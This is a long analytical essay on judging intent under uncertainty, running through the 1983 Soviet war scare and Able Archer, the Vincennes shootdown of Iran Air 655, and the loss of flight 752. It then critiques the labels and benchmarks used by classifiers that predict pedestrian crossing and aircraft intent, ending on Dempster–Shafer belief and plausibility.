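Senior officers saw some of these problems. In August 1984, Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, met Major General Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate. Wolf (1984) recorded the talks in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*. According to Schaefer and colleagues, Shapkin said that the KGB had to revise the indicators and make them more precise, and he worried about "the problem of not getting deceived", though the National Security Archive attributes these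 words to Wolf. In an addendum, Wolf asked for constant assessment of whether developments "actually constitute a crisis or not".

Wolf later wrote that he found these war games "a burdensome waste of time", but that he could not question the orders. He built a situation centre with a direct line to Moscow and put his agents in West Germany to work on the project. The project's monthly reports continued until at least April 1989. In a summary of indicators for a sudden nuclear attack, the September 1987 report recorded that NATO was getting rid of missiles.

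### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO staff held an exercise called Able Archer 83 to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a series of exercises that involved 300,000 people by the Soviet count. Jones has compared the KGB's catalogue with what NATO did that autumn.

| Indicator in the catalogue | What NATO did |
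|---|---|
| Large transfers of American forces by transport aircraft | Flew 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence |
| Preparation of gear against atomic, biological and chemical weapons | Had staff put on such gear and move to an alternate headquarters |
| Significant changes in communications, including orders to deploy nuclear weapons | Tried out a new message format for releasing nuclear weapons |

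A real preparation for war would also have produced all three signs, since armies hold exercises to practise what they would do in one. The comparison has a weakness, because the KGB finished the catalogue only a year later and may have taken some entries from exercises like this one. But even without a catalogue, Soviet commanders had trouble telling exercises from preparations for war. Eight days after Able Archer, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment".

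The order of February 1983 had warned that NATO might attack under the guise of training. Learning that the activity was an exercise could not reassure an officer who accepted this warning. He could have waited to see whether the exercise ended on schedule, but the KGB had started the project to avoid waiting.

According to Gordievsky, headquarters sent its residencies in Western Europe a telegram on 8 or 9 November saying that American bases had gone on alert. There was no such alert. The telegram implied that the countdown to a nuclear strike was one of several possible explanations. The Advisory Board reports that Soviet forces meanwhile moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them, suspended ordinary flights, and kept some aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness.

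American officers now had to interpret equally ambiguous activity. The Soviet forces might have been preparing to strike first, or only to strike back if NATO attacked. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, recommended against raising American readiness. The Board calls his recommendation fortunate but ill-informed. If he had recommended raising readiness, KGB officers might have had a real alert to report.

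### How frightened were the Soviet leaders?

The Advisory Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviet Union, but found it hard to judge how much. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Andropov, who had led the country since November 1982, was probably the only general secretary he served who believed an attack could come at any moment. Colonel General Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that those forces went on combat alert during the exercise and that the chief of the General Staff was in a protected command post.

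Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that Soviet leaders never believed Able Archer was cover for a real attack and never considered striking first. He describes RYaN in 1983 as little more than a fledgling research project. Some witnesses support him. Yesin also said, "We knew that NATO was doing an exercise", although he could not fully exclude a strike. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then a senior member of the General Staff, did not remember Able Archer by name and had felt no immediate threat of war. Andrian Danilevich, a military strategist, remembered frightening moments but thought the KGB exaggerated what it did not understand. Fischer, who had concluded in 1997 that the war scare was real, later wrote that the Soviets were nervous "but not to the point of shaking in their boots".

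There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared the United States might attack one day, but much less that they thought an attack was about to happen. Even the National Security Archive, which takes the danger seriously, finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. The dates also support Miles on RYaN. The KGB had sent out tasks by November 1983, but the new division, the finished catalogue and the blood-donor report all came later. Still, the witnesses spoke years afterwards, and Andropov was ruling from a hospital bed and held his important discussions outside formal Politburo meetings. Historians who infer his fears from the movements of Soviet aircraft face the same difficulty as the KGB officers who watched NATO, because movements alone do not establish intent.

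### American confidence about Soviet intentions

In a formal estimate in May 1984, American intelligence agencies said they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They repeated this in August in almost the same words, and described Soviet talk of war as propaganda.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the evidence did not support such certainty, and it recommended a different way of writing estimates. The May estimate had admitted that analysts lacked adequate information about the Soviet leaders' state of mind. It relied heavily on what they had not detected, especially a general mobilisation. The Board noted that analysts had apparently assumed that Soviet units they had no information about were not on alert. Analysts also found a separate, ordinary explanation for each unusual Soviet action, and so did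 not ask how likely it was that all of them would happen together.

William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent President Reagan a different view in June 1984. He pointed out that some of the Soviet measures were expensive, such as converting tractor factories to build tanks and no longer lending army trucks for the harvest. A government that only wants to frighten foreigners can do so more cheaply with speeches, so costly measures are better evidence that it believes what it says. These measures do not show whether it is preparing to attack or to survive an attack.

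The Board believed the Soviet fear was real, and Miles's work gives reasons to think the Board overstated the danger of Able Archer. The Board's criticism of the estimates does not depend on who is right, because the analysts of 1984 had too little evidence to be sure either way.

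## The shooting down of Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus A300 on its way to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser's crew were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian coast, and flew towards them. They had seven minutes to interpret the aircraft, compared with the months that the analysts of 1984 had to interpret Soviet activity. They mistook it for an F-14 fighter coming to attack and fired two missiles.

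The main record of the decision is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The ship's Aegis combat system, which joins radar, computers and weapons, had recorded the radar's measurements on tape, so Fogarty could compare them with what the crew said they had seen.

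### A military code from another aircraft

A ship can send an aircraft a radio query, which the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. All aircraft can answer in a format called Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit. Three minutes into the flight, however, the ship's identification supervisor reported a Mode II code, 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s.

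Fogarty traced the error to how the supervisor's equipment worked. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. But the device that read transponder replies did not follow the selected aircraft. It kept reading replies from around the airport, where military aircraft were parked, unless he moved the area it covered by hand. The weather that day also made radio signals carry unusually far. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered the query, and the supervisor attached its code to the airliner. Nobody has established which aircraft it was.

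The main Aegis computer never held a Mode II code for the flight, and an officer who repeated the query got only Mode III. By then several people had heard "F-14", and an operator had put that label on the large screens at the front of the control room. Operators could not use the radar to check the label, because they could not tell a large aircraft from a small one on it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his comments on the report that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

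### The climb that the crew called a descent

The captain, Will Rogers, also heard that the aircraft was diving towards him. It was climbing the whole time.

| Distance from the ship | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet, climbing | 12,000 feet, then starting to descend |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet, climbing | 11,000 feet (one man); 7,700 feet (another) |
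| 10 miles, as the first missile left | 12,950 feet, climbing, 385 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |
| 8 miles, as it hit | 13,500 feet, 383 knots | About 7,000 feet |

The large screens could not show altitude, so Rogers depended on what people told him. The altitudes he was given were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the others informed over an internal voice circuit, began to report that it was descending. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire.

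Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have misread his display, or might have called out only the distance. A listener who heard "eleven", "ten" and "nine" could have taken miles for thousands of feet. The figure of 7,800 feet, which at least one man remembered clearly, has another explanation, since the airliner passed through that height as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

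The detection and the track were sound. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. Crowe was less sure that the errors mattered. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, correcting the identification error would not have saved the passengers, because the crew had assumed a hostile purpose before anyone mentioned an F-14.

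Even if the aircraft had been an F-14, that would not have established that it was attacking. The report lists eight occasions in the preceding week when F-14s flew from Bandar Abbas, and describes all of these flights as patrols. American intelligence had no record of Iranian F-14s bombing ships, although it thought they could.

### How an airliner would have looked

Rogers and his officers gave the investigators a long list of signs that had made the aircraft seem hostile. Apart from the military code and the descent, most of these signs were real. Their value as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a hostile aircraft would show them with how often an innocent airliner would.

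| Sign | How probable it was for this airliner |
|---|---|
| It took off from an airfield that the military used | Certain. Civil flights shared the airfield, and ten were scheduled that day |
| It flew towards the ship | Almost certain. The Vincennes was about a mile from the centre line of the airway to Dubai |
| It was lower than most airliners | Certain. It had just taken off, and its assigned height was only 14,000 feet |
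| It was gaining speed | Certain during the early part of a climb |
| It was three or four miles off the centre line | Unknown, but the airway extended ten miles to each side |
| It did not answer on the military radio frequency | Certain. It had no receiver for that frequency |
| It did not answer on the civil distress frequency | Fairly likely. The pilots were busy, and the calls did not make clear which aircraft they meant |

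The signs that could have told an attacker from an airliner, the military code and the dive, were the false ones.

The officers had little basis for judging what the silence on the radio meant. American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, only two of them to airliners. One of these went to a British Airways flight, which answered, turned as instructed, and nearly collided with another airliner.

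The gunfight was a different kind of evidence, because it would have been going on whether or not an airliner took off. It did make an attack more likely. Rogers was right to be more suspicious than on a quiet morning, since Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle with American forces in April and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. But the control tower had not warned the airliner about the fighting, so its pilots had no reason to stay on the ground.

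The timetable was also ambiguous. Crowe stressed that the aircraft took off 27 minutes after the only scheduled departure that could explain it. In its *Memorial*, its written case to the International Court of Justice, the Islamic Republic of Iran (1990) replied that the timetable listed when flights left the gate, and that they normally took off 10 to 15 minutes later. By that reckoning, the flight was 12 to 17 minutes late. The ship's crew could also have noticed that an airliner was due and had not yet passed.

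Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and that no such proof emerged. Few of the signs available to Rogers could have shown that the two were unconnected. In a draft warning to Iran, Fogarty admitted that no navy was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight" and proposed that American ships presume aircraft harmless only above 25,000 feet. His superior, General George Crist, rejected the proposal because talks at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, already covered the matter.

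### Scenario fulfillment

The testimony differed so much from the tapes that Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is convinced that a certain story is unfolding may unconsciously distort what he perceives to fit it. The coordinator was certain that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, so he expected it to dive. In that state, they wrote, "the mind may reject incongruent data".

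On this account, the coordinator looked at a rising altitude and reported a falling one. This goes further than ordinary confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports an existing belief. An observer with that bias might see that the aircraft was climbing and decide that it did not matter.

Other people then passed the error on without checking it. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had the correct altitude on the console in front of him, but he relied on colleagues he had worked with. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Three others supported the report of a descent, though Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. When another officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. Meanwhile, the ship's radio calls changed from "unidentified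 Iranian aircraft" to "Iranian fighter" and then "Iranian F-14", although no new evidence had come in since the single Mode II reading.

Iran called the theory "simply not credible". It argued that about a dozen people could not all have misread a simple display, and that the ship's own radio calls had given correct, rising altitudes. The second point is true but not decisive, because the last call to state an altitude came before Rogers received the reports of a descent. Iran's stronger objection was that the evidence for the misreading consisted of the crew's recollections. The tapes show what the radar measured but not what anyone perceived, and the memory of 7,800 feet shows how unreliable such recollections can be. Scenario fulfillment remains a plausible explanation, but nobody could test it afterwards.

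### The view from USS Sides

USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, decided it was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. He gave four reasons: the aircraft would not pass close to his ship, F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships, it was emitting no radar signals, and similar flights had been harmless before.

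The first two reasons would have held even if the aircraft had been an F-14. Carlson had judged its capability and course, so he could dismiss the threat without identifying the aircraft. Two of his crew identified it as a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. They said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember being told.

The two ships also interpreted the lack of radar signals differently. At first, the lack of signals made Rogers cautious, and he held his fire at 20 miles, where he had planned to shoot. But he also knew that an F-14 could fly with its radar off, so the lack of signals did not rule one out. He was right, but if F-14s usually used their radar, the lack of signals was still some evidence that the aircraft was not one.

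The Sides had aimed its fire-control radar at the aircraft, as if preparing to shoot, and the aircraft did not react. The Islamic Republic of Iran quotes Carlson's later remark that this was "most unusual", because a fighter pilot would normally have tried to evade. Airliners carry no equipment to detect such a beam. The lack of reaction was better evidence than the heading, because an attacker and an airliner would probably have behaved differently. The Vincennes made the same test, and one of its officers thought the aircraft then veered towards another American ship, but the aircraft's recorded course hardly changed.

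Carlson's judgement was right, but his task was easier because his ship was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Iran adds that a third ship, USS Elmer Montgomery, also did not treat the aircraft as hostile, but this is weak evidence because the Montgomery never had it on radar.

### Radio warnings and the question of blame

American officials at first blamed the airliner for ignoring warnings. ICAO's investigators found that the warships had sent eleven warnings, according to UPI (1988). Seven were on a military frequency that the Airbus could not receive. The other four were on the civil distress frequency, which the pilots should have been monitoring. ICAO concluded that the pilots either were not listening to it or did not realise that the calls were for them.

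The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reports that only one of the calls specifically identified the flight. It came from the Sides and included the transponder code. By Iran's account, the pilots had 39 seconds left at that point and spent 11 of them talking to air traffic control. Iran also doubted that the ships had sent the four calls, because two of three allied warships had not heard them, but the third, HMS Beaver, gave the Americans recordings. The calls were sent, but the lack of an answer revealed almost nothing about the pilots' intent. Fogarty himself found the wording of the calls ambiguous and recommended that future warnings include the transponder code.

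Iran objected that the published report had hundreds of deletions and that ICAO had taken much of its evidence from the report. The investigation was also not independent, because Fogarty worked for the command that controlled the ship. But there is good reason to trust the report's account of the flight path, because it contradicted what his own side had first said. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first announced that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying more slowly.

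Fogarty's verdict on the crew is more doubtful. He recommended no discipline, and Crowe had a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser withdrawn. Carlson later wrote that the Vincennes had been "consistently aggressive" before the incident and that someone had nicknamed it "Robo Cruiser". A June 1992 thesis, listed in The Black Vault's *shootdown iran air flight 655 july 3 1988*, looked for organisational causes, whereas other studies had concentrated on stress. Fogarty's report contains evidence that could support an organisational explanation. Rogers had moved his most experienced air-defence officer to a new position that also required talking on the radio, and had given that officer's old position to someone who had not finished qualifying for it.

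In March 1989, ICAO's council attributed the disaster to "events and errors in identification of the aircraft", in a resolution reprinted in ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). This explanation omits the judgment that the aircraft had hostile intent, which Crowe thought would have led Rogers to fire even if the aircraft had been unidentified.

### Training crews to consider other explanations

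The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace it to the Vincennes incident and to the 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark, in which two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors. Because the two crews had made opposite errors, just teaching officers to hesitate would not have solved the problem.

Researchers built a laboratory with six workstations that imitated the control room of an Aegis ship. They recorded each person's actions while varying the workload and the ambiguity of the situation. Most of the training experiments used teams of three or five. Tests of a new display used pairs of officers, one acting as captain and the other as tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons.

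*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the prototype display, which supported two kinds of reasoning. In the first, an experienced officer recognises a familiar situation and knows what to do. In the second, explanation-based reasoning, he must find an account that covers all the evidence. An officer reasoning this way about flight 655 would have had to explain why an attacking F-14 would be climbing and transmitting a civil code.

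In baseline tests, which included peacekeeping scenarios close to shore, Morrison and colleagues found that existing systems served experienced officers poorly. Later work found that both the display and the training improved performance under stress. One experiment confirmed that the training helped but found no clear effect of the stress level itself. This is weak evidence against the stress explanation for the 1988 shootdown, because people in a laboratory do not expect to be hit by a missile.

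A crew that performs better overall may still hold on to a mistaken identification. A direct test would give some crews a false report of an F-14 early in an exercise, then compare how often crews with and without the report fired at an airliner.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Five days earlier an American drone had killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and Iran was expecting an attack. The sensor data were also wrong in this case. Errors had produced a 107-degree discrepancy in how the unit's radar tracked the aircraft, according to AIN's *ICAO Tells Iran To Expedite PS752 Shoot Down Investigation* (2020). The unit mistook the airliner for a hostile aircraft or missile.

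The crew of the Vincennes had an accurate heading for Iran Air 655 but read too much into it. The Iranian unit that shot down Flight 752 had a false heading, so even a careful operator would have been reasoning from the wrong flight path. Correcting the radar would have removed that error, but the operators would still have needed evidence of what the aircraft was and why it was there. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* holds Iran's civilian and military authorities fully responsible and does not accept a technical fault as an excuse. It examines several decisions, including the one to leave the airspace open to airliners that night.

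## Classifiers trained to label intent in pedestrians and aircraft

The people who fired at these two airliners had very little time to judge what each aircraft was there to do. Researchers have tried to automate that judgement by training classifiers to label a track as, for example, "attack" or "surveillance". Others have built similar classifiers for cars, to predict whether a person at the kerb is about to step into the road. Detecting the person is not enough. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) reports that a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting them in 2018, but recognised the coming crash only 1.2 seconds before it.

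A classifier learns from labelled examples, but no sensor records intent, so researchers train on proxy labels. For pedestrians, the proxy has been either what the person did next or onlookers' opinions of what the person intended. For aircraft, it has mostly been an expert's judgement or a rule.

### How onlookers' opinions became labels

Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) created *PIE* (Pedestrian Intention Estimation), the dataset that most later work on pedestrians uses. They drove around downtown Toronto with a camera behind the windscreen, collected over six hours of video, and marked 1,842 pedestrians. They treated intention as a state of mind that observers can only infer, and considered it infeasible to establish the ground truth, because that would have meant interviewing people on the street.

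The researchers instead asked onlookers to watch clips of about three seconds, each with an arrow pointing at one pedestrian, and answer the question "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale. Five people in a laboratory watched every clip, and online workers supplied ten more answers for each. Altogether, more than 700 people gave 27,630 answers. The researchers averaged the answers for each pedestrian, rescaled the average to between 0 and 1, and rounded it to label the pedestrian "intends to cross" or "does not".

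The onlookers agreed closely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their averaged answers scored 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online. Only ten clips averaged exactly "not sure". The hard cases included people at the kerb who were busy with their phones, and people near a bus stop who might have been waiting for the bus. With agreement this high, a new group of onlookers would probably produce much the same labels, but those labels could still be wrong, because people who watch the same three seconds of video can all make the same mistake.

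### Intending to cross and crossing

The video also showed who crossed in front of the car, so Rasouli and colleagues could compare the labels with what happened.

| Onlookers' label | Crossed in front of the car | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to cross | 512 | 898 |
| Does not intend to cross | 2 | 430 |

Only 36% of the people labelled as intending to cross did so in front of the car. The other 898 may have waited for it to pass, changed their minds, or never wanted to cross, and the counts don't distinguish between these cases. Only two people crossed when the onlookers did not expect them to, but the onlookers answered "yes" for 77% of the pedestrians, and someone who answered "yes" every time would have missed nobody. Rasouli and colleagues are therefore too generous when they call the two misses reassuring and conclude that people are particularly good at interpreting others' intentions.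 The onlookers' "no" was more useful, since fewer than one in 200 of the people who received it crossed.

The first models predicted the onlookers' label from half a second of video. A simple recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, was right 63% of the time using only the pedestrian's position in the picture. The best model also used an image of the pedestrian and the immediate surroundings, and was right 79% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases found, was 0.87. If the test clips had the same mix as the whole dataset, a program that always answered "yes" would have been right 77% of the time with the same F1 score, so even the best model barely improved on it.

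Later models did not do much better at this task. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, adapted four of them to choose between "intends to cross", "unsure" and "does not intend to cross". The models were right 70% to 76% of the time, but 75% of the test samples were "intends to cross". With the three categories weighted equally, accuracy was only 41% to 45%, compared with 33% for a program that always gives the same answer. The models also tended to change their answer about the same person from one sample to the next.

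The same paper criticises the field's vocabulary. "Intention prediction" and "action prediction" appear about equally often in the literature, and with few exceptions both mean predicting whether someone will cross. *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025) is typical in that, despite its title, its labels record whether people will cross. JAAD, the other widely used dataset, does include intent labels, but its annotators labelled all bystanders "no intent" and everyone else "crossing intent". Rasouli and Kotseruba judged those labels too biased to use. *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) extends PIE with a reason for each intention, such as giving way to the car. Five professional annotators supplied the reasons after watching the videos, so these too are opinions about the pedestrians.

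### High scores on familiar streets

Models are much better at predicting the crossing itself. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) describes a model that observes a pedestrian for about half a second and predicts whether they will cross one to two seconds later. It combines the person's past and predicted path, the car's speed, and the positions of the road, pavement and other traffic. On the PIE dataset, it was right 93% of the time. Of every 100 people it predicted would cross, 86 did, and it missed 12 of every 100 who crossed. Only about a quarter of the people in such tests cross, so a program that always answered "no" would be right roughly 75% of the time. The model is a real improvement on that, but it predicts an activity rather than an intention.

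Part of the gain comes from using the car's speed as an input. When Landry and Akhloufi removed it, accuracy on PIE fell from 93% to 90%. Vinkestijn and You found a stronger effect in a model that combines images with a list of written cues. Four seconds before the event, removing speed cut the model's F1 score from 0.55 to 0.38, while a version with speed as its only written cue scored 0.56. One likely reason is that human drivers slow down when they notice somebody about to cross. If so, the model partly relies on the driver's judgement, which a self-driving car would not have.

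Most of these scores come from training and testing on the same dataset. Landry and Akhloufi also trained on PIE and JAAD together, without the speed data, and tested on each separately. Their model then scored 88% on PIE. An older model fell from 89% to 61% on PIE and to 20% on JAAD, where it predicted that every pedestrian would cross.

Vinkestijn and You made the test harder by training models only on PIE, which was filmed in Toronto, and testing them on JAAD, which has videos from several places in North America and Europe. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who crosses than to one who does not; guessing gives 0.5. When predicting three seconds ahead, a model called TrEP had an AUC of 0.87 on PIE and 0.44 on JAAD. The other earlier models also fell to about chance or below on JAAD at three and four seconds. Vinkestijn and You's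 own image model did better on JAAD, but its AUC of 0.57 to 0.66 is still poor. The comparison at four seconds uses only 59 samples, so small differences there mean little.

Their analysis of PIE suggests why the models failed. Four seconds before the event, 38% of the people who would cross were moving towards the road, and so were 30% of those who would not. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, so a model that relies on movement can barely distinguish the two groups. Head direction was more informative, since 73% of the crossers had turned their heads towards the road and only 37% of the others had. That ratio of about 2 would raise the chance of crossing from 27%, the share of crossers in these samples, to about 42%, so the person would still be more likely to stay on the pavement.

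Such ratios also depend on local habits. *NightSteps* (2026), a dataset of street crossings filmed at night, includes videos from Amsterdam, where people are more likely than in Tokyo to cross away from a marked crossing. In Amsterdam, standing at the kerb between two marked crossings is therefore stronger evidence that a person is about to cross. A model trained in one city can detect the person equally well in the other but misjudge how likely they are to cross.

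### From a radar track to an intent label

Classifiers for aircraft follow similar steps. *Attention-Enhanced Contrastive BiLSTM for UAV Intention Recognition Under Information Uncertainty* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for drones. The system records nine features at each moment, including speed, acceleration, height, distance, heading, the strength of the radar reflection, and whether the drone's own radar is on. It combines 12 successive moments into one sample. A neural network processes the sequence forwards and backwards, giving more weight to the moments and features that proved useful in training. It then scores every intent on a fixed list and outputs the one with the highest score.

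Other systems use a decision tree, which reaches a label through a series of questions about the features. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020) combined a decision tree with a neural network in *Information Entropy-Based Intention Prediction of Aerial Targets under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*. The network first forecast the target's next state, and the tree then helped to turn that forecast into an intent label.

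Niu and colleagues list six intents: attack, retreat, electronic interference, surveillance, reconnaissance and feint. They compare their list with five earlier lists of four to eight intents, and only one of the five includes civil flight. A classifier without that category cannot label an airliner correctly. It would have had to assign Iran Air 655 a military purpose, and its scores would still have added up to 1.

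A program can at least check whether a flight resembles anything in its training data. *Uncovering drone intentions using control physics informed machine learning* describes a classifier that sorts drone flights into four kinds, and a second network that learns to compress and rebuild the training tracks. When the researchers tested an unfamiliar kind of flight, the classifier spread its scores almost evenly and the second network rebuilt the track badly, which served as a warning. This check would not help with a familiar movement that has an unlisted purpose, such as a straight approach by a lost pilot.

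Niu and colleagues' model chose the labelled intent in 98.25% of test samples and identified 97.6% of the feints, which the paper defines as simulated attacks meant to deceive the enemy. The feint result is a reason to doubt the labels. A good feint looks like an attack until the last moment, so if a program can separate the two almost perfectly by speed, heading and similar features, the examples labelled "feint" must have moved or behaved differently from those labelled "attack". The labels came from the experience of decision-makers, so the score measures agreement with those experts, not how often they would be right about a real opponent.

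Some researchers use even more distant substitutes. *Cue-Grounded Flight-Intent Understanding from Cinematic Air-Combat Scenes* (2026) introduces a dataset of film scenes sorted into 26 categories. Several of these, such as radio communication and high-manoeuvre flight, are activities rather than intentions. A film can help teach a program to recognise a cockpit procedure, but its pilots are following a script.

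Wrong training labels can make a classifier much less accurate. *Aerial Target Intention Recognition Method Integrating Information Classification Processing* reports tests with different rates of wrong labels. An ordinary training method was 81% accurate when 20% of the labels were wrong at random. Its accuracy fell to 50% when 40% were wrong in a systematic way, with certain intents mistaken for certain others. A more robust method reached 84% in the same test. But this kind of test requires a set of labels that researchers accept as correct. If experts consistently mistake lost pilots for attackers, the test labels will contain that mistake too, and a model that repeats it will score well.

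### A "hostile" label made by rule

In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (July 2026), Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj built a system to tell a combat pilot what kind of aircraft is nearby and whether it is hostile, suspicious or non-hostile. Its labels are unusually easy to trace. They had no public data from air combat, so they generated 500 tracks for each of eight target types: fighters, bombers, air-to-air missiles, airliners, small civilian aircraft, small drones, military helicopters and civilian helicopters. Each track lasts 20 seconds, and the system processes it one second at a time.

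The first stage identifies the target's type. Three classifiers each use the target's height, speed, acceleration, turning and radar reflection, and the system combines their outputs. Bombers are hard to separate from airliners on these features, as are military helicopters from civilian ones, so the system can also give either pair as its answer. The classifiers were right 74% to 81% of the time alone and 88% when combined this way, against 85% for a standard way of combining them. The scoring counts "bomber or airliner" as correct for either, although a pilot deciding whether to fire needs to know which it is.

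The second stage labels intent by combining whether a target is "attacking" with the threat level of its type. Bhutia and colleagues took three rules for "attacking" from fighter doctrine. The target must be getting closer, its nose must point closely enough at the pilot's aircraft, and, if it is behind that aircraft, their courses must differ by less than 90 degrees. They also sorted the target types into three threat levels.

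| Type of target | Attacking | Not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Level I: fighter, bomber, air-to-air missile | Hostile | Suspicious |
| Level II: military helicopter, small drone, either of the "or" answers, unknown | Hostile (but also listed under suspicious) | Non-hostile |
| Level III: airliner, civilian helicopter, small civilian aircraft | Suspicious | Non-hostile |

A decision tree then learned to predict these labels from six numbers for each second of flight. Three gave the system's belief in each threat level, and three gave the fraction of the second in which each attack rule held. The tree was right 93% of the time, but the same rules had decided which seconds counted as attacking, so its inputs already contained nearly all the information needed to determine the labels.

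That figure measures how well the tree recovered the three rules. A person who knew each target's type and applied the rules by hand could score 100%, apart from the overlap in Level II, without learning what any pilot wanted. A program had calculated the tracks, so there were no pilots. If Bhutia and colleagues had labelled fighters "non-hostile" whenever they were not attacking, they could have trained a new tree on the same tracks and probably obtained a similar accuracy with a different definition of hostile.

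In one demonstration, the system labels a fighter suspicious, then hostile when it turns towards the pilot's aircraft, then suspicious again when it turns away. The label changes with the fighter's heading, but a real fighter pilot might turn away to get into position for another attack, without any change in intent.

The threat levels also rate an aircraft as more threatening when the system is unsure what it is. Bhutia and colleagues argue, reasonably, that an uncertain answer is better for a pilot than a wrong one. But "bomber or airliner" and "unknown" are both in Level II, so either meets the definition of hostile when it approaches. An approaching airliner is classed as only suspicious if the system identifies it, but can be classed as hostile if the system cannot decide what it is.

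The simulation could cause a similar problem because it limits airliners to 105 metres per second, or about 204 knots. Iran Air 655 was flying at 385 knots when the Vincennes fired, and only fighters and helicopters, of the eight simulated types, can fly that fast in the simulation.

Bhutia and colleagues compared three methods of classifying intent. A decision tree alone scored 93%, a standard way of combining its outputs over time scored 85%, and their own method scored 93%. The standard method did badly because it kept giving weight to early evidence after the target had changed course. Their method discards earlier evidence when new evidence conflicts with it too strongly. It was as accurate as the tree alone but gave its correct answers with more confidence. That is an improvement only if the tree's confidence scores were too low, which would need a calibration check to establish. They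 acknowledge that their method does not model deceptive behaviour, which they call common in real combat.

### Belief and plausibility

The "evidential reasoning" in the paper's title is Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of handling evidence that does not settle between the possible answers. An ordinary classifier must divide its whole score among the single labels. In evidence theory a source may instead assign some of its weight, called mass, to a set of labels without dividing it further. The masses add up to 1. Two numbers then describe each answer A:

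Belief(A) = the total mass on A and on any set wholly inside A

Plausibility(A) = the total mass on every set that has something in common with A

Suppose a source assigns a mass of 0.3 to "hostile", 0.2 to "not hostile", and the remaining 0.5 to the set containing both. The belief in "hostile" is 0.3, because only that much of the evidence supports it specifically. The plausibility is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, because only 0.2 counts against it. Belief and plausibility differ by the 0.5 that the source did not assign to either label alone.

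A single score would hide that gap. Bhutia and colleagues compute one with a standard conversion that divides unassigned mass equally among the labels it covers, so two very different aircraft can receive the same score.

| | Mass on hostile | Mass on not hostile | Unassigned | Belief to plausibility | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.55 |
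| Aircraft B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 to 0.55 | 0.55 |

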